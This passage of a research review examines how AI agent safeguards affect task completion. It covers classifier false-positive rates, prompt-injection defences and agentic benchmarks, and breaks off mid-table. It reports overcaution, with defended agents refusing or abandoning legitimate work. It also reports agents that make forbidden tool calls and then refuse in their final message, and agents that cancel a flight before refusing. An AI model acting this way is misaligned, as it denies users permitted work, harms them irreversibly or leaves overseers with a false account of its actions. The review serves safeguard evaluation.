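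In both stages, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to get an action approved, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach the classifier. But the classifier also lacks some useful evidence. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123", for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a query result or made it up.

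Anthropic published these error rates:

| | Benign actions blocked (10,000 employee tool calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false positives, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The 52 real cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. About nine of them were missed, a rate of 17%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

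In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

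A company would accept this tradeoff because, by the survival formula, a false positive rate of 8.5% would make long unattended tasks nearly impossible, even with good recovery. But these rates are from an early version of auto mode. Anthropic has since added many rules about what to block and relaxed others, so the current rates could be higher or lower.

### Which actions the 0.4% is a share of

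The formula works only if $f$ is measured on the same kind of actions that $n$ counts. Anthropic defines the false positive rate as the share of benign actions that the classifier blocks, and measured it on real tool calls by its employees. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls include those that the first two tiers allow without a check.

Suppose an agent makes 400 tool calls in a run, the classifier checks 100 of them, and any error ends the run. If the 0.4% is a share of checked calls, 67% of such runs finish. If it is a share of all calls, the exponent is 400 instead of 100, and only 20% finish. Either reading is possible. The description of the sample as "real traffic" suggests all calls, but the separate rate for the first stage suggests only the calls that the classifier judged.

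OpenAI reported the numbers of both reviewed actions and total actions for a similar system. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews requests by the coding agent Codex to act outside its sandbox. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. It therefore approved about 99% of the actions it reviewed, and 99.93% of all actions were either approved or needed no review.

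Codex continued by a safer route after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. At that rate, 97% of runs with 100 actions of any kind would avoid such a stop, compared with 66% of runs with 100 reviewed actions. A company can choose whichever rate sounds better, and a reader who applies it to the wrong number of actions will badly misjudge how often runs stop.

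### What the agent does after a block

Anthropic acknowledged that even a false-positive rate of 0.4% would be a serious problem on long tasks if each false positive ended the session. Auto mode therefore returns each denial to the agent as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. Anthropic says a false positive then leads to a single retry, and the agent "usually finds an alternative path". The post gives no recovery rate. At a 0.4% rate over 100 checked actions, false positives could end anywhere from 4% of runs, if the agent recovers from 90% of them, to 33%, if it never recovers.

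After three denials in a row or twenty in total, the software hands the run over to a human. This guards against an agent that an attacker has hijacked or that pursues its task too persistently. In the March design, if no human was present, the software ended the run at either limit.

Anthropic has since changed that last rule. According to *Permission modes*, part of its current documentation, an unattended run that reaches either limit now continues without the blocked action. This lets runs succeed when the action was optional. But if the task was to upload a nightly report and the classifier keeps blocking the upload, the run will finish without uploading it. For tasks like this, a deployer who counts only terminated runs would see an improvement, even though benign utility would stay the same.

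OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar limit for Codex, which interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Codex also tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome by another route. The agent may continue only with a "materially safer" alternative, and must otherwise stop and ask.

Safeguards differ in how much they tell the agent about a denial. Codex passes on the reviewer's reasons. In most sessions, Claude Code now names only the rule that the classifier matched, such as "Data Exfiltration". *StepGuard* deliberately hides the guard's reasoning and returns a general prompt to reflect. An agent given a specific reason should correct a legitimate action more easily, but a hijacked agent could use the same information to disguise a harmful one.

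Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable way forward after more than half of denials. Their count includes correct denials, so it probably overstates recovery from false ones. An agent that tries something reckless can usually do the job in a safer way, but an agent wrongly blocked from paying a genuine invoice has no safer substitute, because the payment is the job. An agent may also find an acceptable way forward without completing the task correctly, which $r$ in the formula requires. The very low recovery rates in *The Verifier Tax* don't settle the value of $r$ either, since those agents failed most of their tasks anyway.

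### When blocks are not independent

The formula assumes that each checked action carries the same risk, independent of the others. Real blocks come in clusters, because information missing from a safeguard affects every action that depends on it. For example, auto mode's classifier by default trusts only the folder the agent is working in and the online repositories connected to it. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that the classifier blocks writes to the team's own cloud storage until someone lists that storage as trusted, and that repeated denials for one destination usually mean the classifier lacks context.

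Some kinds of action also produce more false positives than others. *StepGuard* tested its guard on recorded actions, and 134 of the 307 false positives (43.6%) were legitimate uses of sensitive tools. An agent that pays invoices uses a sensitive tool in every run, so its false positive rate is probably well above the average for all agents.

Suppose a company's agents take 100 checked actions per run. In nine runs out of ten, the safeguard blocks nothing. In the tenth, the agent has to upload a file to a company server that the safeguard doesn't recognise. It tries four times, the safeguard blocks every attempt, and the task fails. The safeguard produces only four false positives per 1,000 actions, or 0.4%, but causes 10% of runs to fail.

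With no recovery, the formula predicts a survival rate of 67%, which is much too low. It assumes that blocks are spread over many runs, but here they are concentrated in a few runs, each of which a single block would have ruined. Differences in risk between tasks always raise survival above the formula's prediction when there is no recovery and the average false positive rate is held fixed.

If the company instead uses a recovery rate of 90% taken from elsewhere, the formula predicts 96%, which is too high. Under the formula, the agent has a fresh 90% chance of recovering after each block, but in the real runs the second, third and fourth attempts fail for the same reason as the first. Repeated retries therefore make a high recovery rate misleading, so a tester should count recovery once per blocked run, based on whether the agent completed the task, rather than once per block.

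The limit of three denials in a row shows how much the clustering matters. If false positives were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, about one in 160,000 runs of 100 checked actions would contain three in a row. In practice, such streaks happen often enough that Anthropic tells users what usually causes them.

Sometimes the software itself makes one block lead to others. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes how Claude Code stored the classifier's verdict on a network address. In an unattended run, one denial then applied to every later connection to that address, so a single mistake early in the run could block a service that the agent needed throughout. Claude Code now reviews the addresses together with each command.

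#### Longer tasks

The formula accounts for the larger $n$ of longer tasks, but $f$ may also rise with task length. Auto mode's classifier treats anything the agent decides for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it, and several hours into a task the agent is likely to be taking steps that weren't in the original request. Even an explicit approval normally covers only one destructive action, so the classifier will block the next one. If $f$ does rise with task length, a rate measured on short sessions will underestimate the losses on long ones.

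Research on agents' own errors shows how hard it is to establish whether risk rises during a task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) concludes that it does and advises deployers to plan for a lower success rate than the simple product predicts. Ord, who had first suggested a constant risk, concluded in 2026 that risk falls as the task goes on. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that the curve of success against task length can't show whether risk rises or falls.

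The reason is a selection effect, which Ord noted in a footnote to the 2025 paper. If some tasks carry a high constant risk and others a low one, the high-risk runs fail early. The remaining runs are mostly low-risk, so the average risk appears to fall even though it never changes within any task. The same would happen with safeguards, so a low rate of blocks late in long sessions could just mean that those agents were working in places where the classifier rarely blocks actions.

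Repeated runs of the same task help to separate these explanations. If 90% of guarded runs survive, both runs of a pair should survive 81% of the time if failures are random, and 90% of the time if the same tasks always fail. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in METR's data on unguarded agents, 83% of sets of repeated runs had the same outcome in every run, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. Agents' failures are evidently much more concentrated on particular tasks than chance would predict, and the documentation on denials suggests that the failures safeguards cause are too.

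Zhao's analysis of the METR data gives some evidence that risk rises within tasks. For five leading models in the first release, the results contradict a constant or falling average risk, given several assumptions that the data can't test. In the later release, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. Settling the question would take experiments that vary the length of the same task. Until someone does this for safeguards, the formula is only a rough guide for runs much longer than those used to measure $f$.

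### A denial in one session out of ten

Data from one Anthropic customer, the software company Gusto, provide a rough check on real work. According to Vorwerck, Gusto found an auto mode denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026. Anthropic repeats the figure as evidence that the classifier has a real effect without slowing legitimate tasks.

The figure can't support both parts of that claim, because it doesn't separate correct denials from false ones. One Gusto engineer recalled that the agent had been drifting from the original request when the classifier stopped it. That denial was correct and counts as a benefit. Depending on how many of the other denials were also correct, the share of sessions with a false refusal could be anywhere from zero to about one in ten.

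The proper measure is the share of runs with no unsafe actions by the agent in which the guardrail still intervened at least once. *DreamGuard* (2026), a paper on another guardrail, defines this measure. Computing it for Gusto would require someone to read the transcripts and judge each denial.

The 10% is still useful as an upper bound. A false block can only spoil a session that contains a block, so at most about 10% of Gusto's sessions lost work this way, and fewer if some denials were correct or the agents recovered. This bound applies only to Gusto's mix of work. One of its engineers described sessions of about twenty minutes, while another customer in the same article lets an agent run from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

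Gusto's 10% can't be checked against the 0.4% per action without knowing how long the sessions were and whether each denial was correct. If blocks were independent, a session with about 26 checked actions would have a 10% chance of a false positive, and one with 100 would have a 33% chance. Gusto's figure is therefore equally consistent with short sessions and scattered false positives, long sessions and clustered ones, or a false positive rate well below 0.4% and many correct denials.

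### Agents that give up part of a task

The formula counts a run as either lost or intact, but an agent can drop some parts of a multi-part task and complete the rest. *AgentGuard*, the study of 15 learned guardrails for a coding agent, measured this partial loss directly. Its guardrails are written rules that the agent reads before acting. They don't intercept actions, so the study calls a guardrail "triggered" when the agent itself decides to follow the rule.

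The rules came from 461 records of earlier failures. The researchers then ran Claude Code with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 on each of 100 other tasks, three times with the rules and three times without, for a total of 600 runs. Every task contained one planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file, among legitimate steps. The agent was supposed to deal with the problem and finish the rest of the task.

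Three reviewers judged what the rules had changed in each of the 300 guarded runs. The 55 runs that lost legitimate work (18.3%) fall into three groups:

- In 29 runs, the rules prevented an abnormal action but the agent also dropped legitimate work.
- In 25 runs, the agent dropped legitimate work and the rules brought no benefit.
- In one run, the agent dropped legitimate work and also did something abnormal that it hadn't done without the rules.

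In a separate count, the agent needlessly refused, skipped or abandoned legitimate work in 58 guarded runs and in none of the unguarded ones. This is good evidence that the rules did harm mainly by making the agent give up.

With the rules, the number of runs in which the agent completed all the legitimate work fell from 147 (49%) to 126 (42%), which could be due to chance. That drop of 21 is much smaller than the 55 runs, almost one in five, in which the agent abandoned work it could have done, presumably because many of those runs would have been incomplete anyway. Full success, which also required the agent to handle the planted problem and do nothing abnormal, rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. By that stricter standard, the rules were a clear improvement despite the abandoned work.

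The 18.3% should not be used as a false positive rate in the survival formula. Every task contained something that could trigger the rules, whereas most ordinary tasks don't, so losses in normal use would probably be lower. The reviewers could also see which runs had the rules, which may have influenced their judgement of the rules' effects. A small model may also give up more easily than a stronger one. The result still shows that an agent can leave legitimate work undone even when nothing blocks its actions, and a log of blocked tool calls would not record those failures.

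## What single-turn tests show and what they miss

*AgentGuard* used 600 runs and three reviewers to find this kind of loss. Safeguard developers often report single-turn tests, which score one reply to one prompt and take much less work. Some of these tests measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, and others measure how good its answers are. Both suit chatbots, but they can mislead when applied to agents, because a safeguard that barely changes the score can ruin an agent's performance, and a model that refuses harmful requests in chat may carry them out when it has tools.

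### How the scores work

*XSTest* (2023) tests models with safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. The share a model refuses is its false positive rate per request. Several leading models of the time refused many of these prompts. One configuration of Llama 2, for example, would not explain how to blow up a balloon and called the question meaningless. The paper attributes these refusals to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to certain words.

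*OR-Bench* (2024) applies the same idea on a larger scale, with automatically generated prompts. It counts a refusal as false whenever a safe and plausible answer is possible, even if the request is borderline, such as a shop owner asking which shoplifting methods to look out for.

AlpacaEval measures general helpfulness. A model answers 805 instructions, and a second model compares each answer with one from a reference model. The score, called the win rate, is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the test is fast, cheap and repeatable, and its developers validated it against 20,000 human judgements.

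The first version of AlpacaEval favoured long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) describes AlpacaEval 2, which estimates how much of the judge's preference comes from length and removes that part. This raised the benchmark's correlation with a popular chatbot ranking from 0.93 to 0.98. But the correction is incomplete. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length of answer requested.

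Win rates from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on the reference model. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) used an old OpenAI model as the reference, and two small undefended models won over 70% of comparisons against it. GPT-4o is much stronger than either of them but wins only 54% against a version of GPT-4.

A developer can run single-turn tests after every change to a model, and they are good at finding refusals triggered by particular words. But they give the model no tools and end after one reply, so they can't show how a safeguard's errors add up over a long task. They also miss agents that can no longer write a valid tool call, safeguards that block the eighth step of a task, and agents that repeat a refused step until they run out of turns.

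### Seven nearly equal scores

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scored several defences on both AlpacaEval 2 and AgentDojo. The paper's own defence, DataFilter, is a small language model that reads the user's request and each piece of outside data, deletes any planted instructions, and passes on the rest. It has to distinguish planted instructions from harmless ones, such as the to-do list in one of AgentDojo's emails. An early version that couldn't see the user's request stopped every attack in AgentDojo by deleting anything that looked like an instruction, including legitimate content.

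The table gives results for GPT-4o with no attack present.

| Defence | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | AgentDojo benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 81.4% |
| Sandwich (repeats the user's request) | 54.2% | 82.5% |
| DataFilter | 54.1% | 79.4% |
| Spotlight (marks off outside data) | 53.1% | 77.3% |
| PromptArmor (finds and removes planted text) | 55.1% | 72.2% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 53.6% | 71.1% |
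| DataSentinel (detector) | 53.6% | 36.6% |

DataFilter lowers scores only slightly on both tests, since its 2-point drop on AgentDojo is about two tasks out of 97. The two detectors have identical AlpacaEval win rates, but DataSentinel lowers the agent's benign utility by about 45 points and the other detector by about 10, so a buyer who saw only the AlpacaEval column would have no reason to avoid DataSentinel. PromptArmor has the best win rate in the table but still loses 9 points on agent tasks.

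Wang and colleagues explain that AlpacaEval's tasks are too simple to trigger false alarms. Also, only 208 of the 805 instructions come with any data, so a defence that inspects data has nothing to flag by mistake in about three quarters of the test.

The paper's headline figures for lost utility, 1.0% for DataFilter and 4.1% for PromptArmor, are averages over AlpacaEval 2 and AgentDojo. Neither defence reduced utility on AlpacaEval 2, so the averages are roughly half the loss on AgentDojo's agent tasks.

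### *The Autonomy Tax*

The defences in that table work outside the model. *The Autonomy Tax*, published in March 2026, examines defences that train the model itself to resist prompt injection. It notes that such defences typically reject over 90% of attacks in single-turn tests, with false positive rates below 5%, and then tests how the defended models perform as agents. Each agent had up to ten steps for each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. The study covers three defences:

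- **StruQ** separates trusted instructions from untrusted data with special markers and trains the model to obey only the instructions. The original paper, *StruQ* (2024), reports minimal impact on utility.
- **SecAlign** shows the model a good and a bad response to the same prompt and trains it to prefer the good one. The original paper found no loss on AlpacaEval 2 for the two instruction-tuned models it defended.
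- **Meta SecAlign** is a later version that Meta released as a finished model. It puts untrusted data in a separate type of message.

The researchers trained their own StruQ and SecAlign versions of two models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Meta SecAlign builds on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model and defence | Failed at first step | "Completed" | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, none | 3.1% | 86.6% | 13.4% |
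| Llama-3-8B, StruQ | 77.3% | 80.4% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, SecAlign | 47.4% | 63.9% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta SecAlign | 5.2% | 85.6% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B, none | 2.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| Mistral-7B, StruQ | 76.3% | 14.4% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B, SecAlign | 46.4% | 1.0% | 99.0% |

The first-step failures are the most striking result because the agent has read only its instructions and the user's task by then. Most of these failures were malformed tool calls with StruQ and refusals with SecAlign. When asked to find a quarterly report in a folder, the SecAlign version of Llama replied that it couldn't access files, although its instructions listed the tools for doing so.

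Other failures came later in the task. The SecAlign version of Mistral had to check a bank balance and transfer money if the balance was high enough. It checked the balance, then refused to continue at each of the nine remaining steps. A single-turn test could not have recorded this combination of a late refusal and a retry loop.

#### What "completed" means

Completion and timeout rates add up to 100% in every row of the table. The paper defines "completed" inconsistently. One appendix requires a correct result, while another says the software recognises completion even if the result is wrong. The second definition fits the rates, because under the first there should also be runs that finished in time with a wrong result, which would bring the total below 100%.

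Other results also suggest that "completed" only means "stopped in time". Llama-3-8B's 86.6% completion rate would put it above GPT-4o, which scored 69.0% in the original AgentDojo study and 81.4% in Wang and colleagues' tests. With StruQ, only 22.7% of Llama's runs began with a valid action, yet 41.2% finished within two steps. So in at least 18.5% of runs, the agent failed at the first step and stopped by the second, apparently without using a tool, which makes it very unlikely to have completed those tasks.

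The study counts a task as completed even if the agent quickly gives a wrong answer, so it doesn't measure benign utility. The real loss of utility could be larger or smaller than the drop in completion. StruQ, for example, may have reduced Llama's utility by far more than the reported 6 points.

#### Which comparisons hold

The abstract compares timeouts on 99% of tasks with 13% for baselines, but the two figures come from different models. SecAlign still caused large increases in both, from 49.5% to 99% for Mistral and from 13.4% to 36.1% for Llama.

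In the later steps, the researchers also added attack-like phrases to 30% of tool results to see whether certain words would set off the defences. These phrases, which would be rarer in ordinary work, may have caused some of the timeouts but not the first-step failures.

More seriously, the study's version of SecAlign differs from the original. In the original training data, the good response answers the user's request and ignores the planted text. For example, if the user wants a Python function and the data contain a stray question about dinosaurs, the good response is the function. *The Autonomy Tax* instead gives an example where the user wants a file's contents listed and the good response begins "I cannot execute instructions from file contents". A model trained on such examples learns to refuse, so its refusals at the first step are weak evidence about the published method.

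Prompt formats may also explain some failures. The original SecAlign paper warns that performance may "drop unpredictably" if users depart from the exact format used in training. For StruQ, the researchers checked whether their software was rejecting valid actions only because the model had wrapped them in markers. The software removed the markers before reading each action, and the researchers found by manual inspection that most failures had other causes, such as malformed structure. The appendix doesn't give the number of outputs inspected or describe a similar check for SecAlign. The StruQ check also can't distinguish a model that has lost the ability to use tools from one that would work with a different prompt.

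Meta SecAlign is the best evidence against the paper's general claim that defence training destroys competence. It failed at the first step on only 5.2% of tasks and completed just one task (1 percentage point) fewer than the baseline. With tool results in the message type Meta intended for them, its completion rate rose to 89.7%, above the baseline. But the baseline is undefended Llama-3-8B, while Meta SecAlign builds on Llama-3.1-8B, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the defence.

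The paper also reports that defended models resist attacks less well than undefended ones. On a set of 289 harmful prompts, Llama refused 82.7% without a defense, 37.4% with StruQ and 26.7% with SecAlign. However, the set includes 160 prompts chosen because an undefended model refused them and a defended one complied, so the selection produced much of the drop. The paper acknowledges that the set is meant to reveal kinds of failure rather than estimate overall performance.

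The study is still good evidence that some defence training can break tool use in small models from 2023 and 2024. It can't show how much legitimate work such training prevents, or that this loss is unavoidable.

### What SecAlign's developers found

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), who developed SecAlign, haven't answered *The Autonomy Tax* directly, but their paper *Meta-SecAlign* provides stronger evidence for its central point. They retested their earlier method on a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and concede that it substantially reduces utility, especially on agent tasks. Benign utility on AgentDojo fell from 59.8% to 6.2%, while the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 44.2% to 38.7%. The 5.5-point AlpacaEval drop is about as large as the change *Following Length Constraints* produced just by asking for longer or shorter answers.

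The two tests differed even more clearly in one of their experiments, where a version trained on the model's own responses lost only 1 point on AlpacaEval 2 but 44 points on AgentDojo. Some other single-turn tests did reveal a problem. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell by 11 points. The choice of single-turn test therefore matters, although even this drop gave little idea of how badly the agent would do.

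The developers traced the problem to SecAlign's training data, where the planted instruction always came at the end of the outside data. The model learned the shortcut of ignoring whatever instruction came last. An agent typically receives a long system prompt full of instructions, followed by the user's request, so the defended model treated the request as the planted instruction and returned an empty reply. AlpacaEval 2 mostly missed the problem, presumably because its prompts rarely have this structure.

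The remedy was to put about half the planted instructions at the start of the data and to use the model's own responses as training examples. Either change alone left AgentDojo utility at 15.5%, but together they raised it to 84.5%. The undefended model scored 59.8% because it often failed to produce a usable tool call or got stuck in a loop. The researchers can't fully explain why the defended model did better, and the gain did not appear in other models. The new method lowered three other models' utility by 1.0 to 2.1 points, or one or two tasks each, though the loss may be larger on harder tasks.

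These results are more reliable than those of *The Autonomy Tax* because they come from comparing each model with its own undefended version and measuring whether it completed the task. They support the warning about single-turn tests and suggest that most of the damage came from a flaw in the training data that developers can fix.

### The argument against refusal

Li and Zhao, who also wrote *The Autonomy Tax*, argue more broadly in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) that refusal is the wrong tool for making agents safe. They reason that when a chatbot writes instructions for a crime, the harm is in the text, so the model can prevent it by refusing to write them. But when an agent deletes a customer's account, the command looks the same whether or not the user was entitled to have it deleted. The harm depends on whether the action exceeds the authority the user granted, and on whether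 the instruction came from the user or from planted text.

They also argue that refusal is too crude because it can only allow or stop an action, when safety often requires a narrower action. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy one folder. The agent could use a tool that reaches only that folder or one that reaches the whole account. A test that records only whether the agent refused would score both choices the same.

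Li and Zhao propose three separate yes-or-no measures:

- **Competence** ($C$): the action accomplishes what the user wanted.
- **Restraint** ($R$): the action stays within the authority the user granted.
- **Resistance** ($B$): the action doesn't follow an attacker's instructions.

An action is aligned only if all three conditions hold, written $S^* = C \land R \land B$. In the invoice example, the agent must pay the right bill, use no more access than the payment needs, and not act on text planted in the invoice. In the proposed design, a program outside the model would enforce the limits by comparing each tool call with the user's permissions, then allowing it, narrowing it or passing it to a human.

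They base their position on two claims that evidence could refute. The first is that safety training can make a model less safe. The second is that no training on inputs and outputs can teach a model to act safely, because what the model reads lacks the necessary information.

The evidence for the first claim is weak. Li and Zhao's main example is a defended model that carries out disguised requests, such as one to delete an account, 78% of the time. That figure comes from selected prompts in *The Autonomy Tax*, so it shows that such cases exist, but not that the training made the model less safe overall.

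Li and Zhao's second claim depends on a step they don't justify. They show that the user's authority is missing from the agent's output, then treat it as missing from the input too. But an agent usually reads the user's request, and its instructions can state what it may do. Software can also mark which text came from the user and which from a tool. *Meta-SecAlign* trains a model to use this marking. On AgentDojo, this training cut the attack success rate of Llama-3.3-70B from 14.7% to 1.9% without reducing benign utility. Training can therefore teach a model at least part of what Li and Zhao say it can't.

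The software can mark every tool result as untrusted, which answers the objection that marking only works if someone has already identified the hostile content. *The Autonomy Tax* marked every tool result this way in its own test of Meta SecAlign on agent tasks.

Other work also suggests that safety training can teach more than refusal. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains agents to carry out safe requests, ask for approval of sensitive ones and refuse dangerous ones. The paper reports that utility stayed reasonably high on two tool-calling tests.

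Li and Zhao make a stronger case for limits outside the model. Training makes bad actions less likely but can't rule them out, and Chen and colleagues say that their model remains vulnerable to strong attacks adapted to it. But external limits have drawbacks too. In Wang and colleagues' tests, restricting GPT-4o to tools chosen in advance reduced benign utility from 81.4% to 68.0%. Someone also has to turn a request like "pay the December invoice" into exact permissions. Li and Zhao list this as an open problem, along with how many false blocks are acceptable.

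### When a model refuses in words and acts anyway

A good refusal score in chat can also make an agent look safer than it is. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models tools for fields such as finance and healthcare and asked them to do forbidden things. Every model, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, sometimes made the forbidden tool call and then refused in its final message. Even when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised, this happened 219 times, in about 5% of the runs with harmful requests under that prompt.

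Some of these cases are less alarming than they sound, because in four of the six fields any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counted as forbidden. A run in which the agent looked up a record and then refused to share it would count as a contradiction, even though the user never received the data. Changing the system prompt also shifted the share of runs free of forbidden calls by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model.

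*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap more directly by testing five open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on matched versions of the same requests with and without tools. The software recorded tool calls without running them. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call in the ordinary version with tools. The versions with tools also named specific tools, so the change in wording may explain part of the gap.

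Refusal rates in chat were a poor guide to what the models did with tools:

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% |

Command-R looks the safest of the three partly because it seldom calls tools, even for benign requests. It called a tool for just 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama. For harmful requests the figure was only 11%, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

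Gupta and colleagues then tried to close the gap by strengthening the internal signal associated with refusal. In Mistral and Llama, the strength that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of benign tool calls. Weaker settings removed fewer benign calls, and one reduced Mistral's unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful requests without reducing benign tool use. The signal mostly controlled whether a model acted, and the calls that remained were usually still unsafe. This supports Li and Zhao's point that refusal is a crude control, at least for these models.

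Newer models have the problem too, though the average effect is smaller. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 image-processing models on harmful requests paired with pictures. The models could answer directly or first use tools, for example to zoom in or read text. All 11 refused less often with tools, and the share of harmful requests they failed to refuse rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points. For GPT-5.4 it rose from 14.6% to 16.8%, and for Claude Opus 4.7 from 20.8% to 25.5%. The study scored the final answer rather than any harmful action, so it shows that tool use weakens refusal even when the harm is in the text of the answer.

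The researchers suggest that the request gets buried under tool results. Repeating the request just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6% on average, which supports this explanation. Failures were also more common in runs with more tool calls, but this is weaker evidence because a model that refuses early would probably make few tool calls anyway.

An agent can also refuse too late. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Some cancel the flight, find no suitable seat and then tell the user they can't complete the request. The user no longer has a flight, but someone who read only the last message would see a sensible refusal.

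Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and refuse or ask a question in the other. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always refuses or always acts scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and 13 models scored below 50%. In 97 of the pairs, the reason to stop appears only after the agent has started using its tools.

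## Choosing tasks that can reveal the cost

Tests of whole tasks can also miss the harm a safeguard does, because it only lowers performance on tasks that depend on something it disturbs. The defence in *Render Before Reading* turns every tool result into a picture of the text, since models are less likely to follow instructions they see in an image. This lowered three models' scores by between 0.9 and 2.1 points on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where an agent repairs real software, two of the same models fell by 9 and 10 points, and the third did not fall. An agent that misreads one letter of a customer's complaint can usually still help, but an edit to source code must match the existing text exactly.

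The effect of AgentDojo's own injection detector also depends on the tasks. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, the detector lowered GPT-4o's benign utility from 83.0% to 41.5% on AgentDojo and from 51.7% to 6.9% on τ-bench. The drops are similar in percentage points, but the agent completed 50% fewer tasks on AgentDojo and 87% fewer on τ-bench.

For defences against prompt injection, four features of a task matter most: whether the agent has to change its plan, whether it has to follow helpful instructions from outside, the length of the trajectory, and the number of tools. Suppose the agent paying the December invoice submits the payment, and the bank replies that transfers above $500 need a one-time password, which it has just emailed. The agent now has to go back to the inbox, find the password and enter it. If it ignores the bank's instruction, it can't pay. The survival formula describes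 the effect of trajectory length, and more tools give a safeguard more chances to withhold one the agent needs.

### When the first plan is good enough

Most tasks in AgentDojo have little of this. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AgentDojo task takes 3.49 steps on average, and that only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. For the others, a model can work out the sequence of calls from the request alone. To pay the bill in a named file, for example, it reads the file and sends the money.

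A defence can therefore do well on AgentDojo by holding the agent to its first plan. Actions outside that plan are probably attacks, so forbidding them stops most attacks but few legitimate steps. If such a defence made the agent fail all six replanning tasks but did not affect the others, benign utility would fall by at most 6.2 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 97 tasks.

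Debenedetti and colleagues, who developed AgentDojo, warned that their tool restriction, usually called Tool Filter, fails when the result of one tool call determines what the agent must do next. They asked other researchers to add tasks that would defeat it.

Fixed plans can still fail on AgentDojo for another reason, probably mistakes by the planning model. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a defence of the same name, compares a policy fixed at the start with one that changes during the run. The two did about equally well on tasks of one or two steps, but from three steps on, success dropped sharply with the fixed policy and held steady with the changing one. By Li and colleagues' count, few of those longer tasks need a change of plan, so the model could in principle have planned most of them correctly at the start.

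AgentDojo also reveals the cost of filters, at least in some of its suites (groups of tasks that share a simulated environment). The 35-point loss that the filter PIGuard caused for DeepSeek-v4-Pro came from 57 ordinary AgentDojo tasks. *AutoDojo* breaks down the results by suite for a smaller model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash:

| Suite | Tasks completed without a defence | With PIGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
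| Slack (office chat) | 20 of 21 | 9 of 21 |
| Travel | 16 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

PIGuard reduced the agent's performance by 44 points on average, but it had no effect on the banking tasks and made the agent useless on the travel tasks. Neither a bank nor a travel agency could therefore use the average to predict how PIGuard would affect its own agent.

### Tasks that force a change of plan

AgentDyn, first published in February 2026, supplies the kind of tasks that Debenedetti and colleagues had asked for. Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks by hand, 20 each in suites for shopping, managing code on GitHub and daily life. Every task requires the agent to change its plan and includes at least one helpful instruction that the agent must read to succeed. The three suites have 28 attacker goals in total, and pairing each goal with the 20 tasks in its suite gives 560 attacked runs.

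| Average per task | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 3.49 | 7.10 |
| Tools available | 19.87 | 33.33 |
| Applications involved | 1.38 | 3.17 |

AgentDyn's environment also responds to the agent's actions, while AgentDojo's inboxes and web pages have fixed contents. For example, an agent in AgentDyn can fill in a form to request an invoice and then receive an email with the file attached.

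Li and colleagues tested ten defences, nine of which work with any model. These are the results for GPT-4o, with benign utility measured on 60 tasks and attack success on 560 runs:

| Defence | Benign utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
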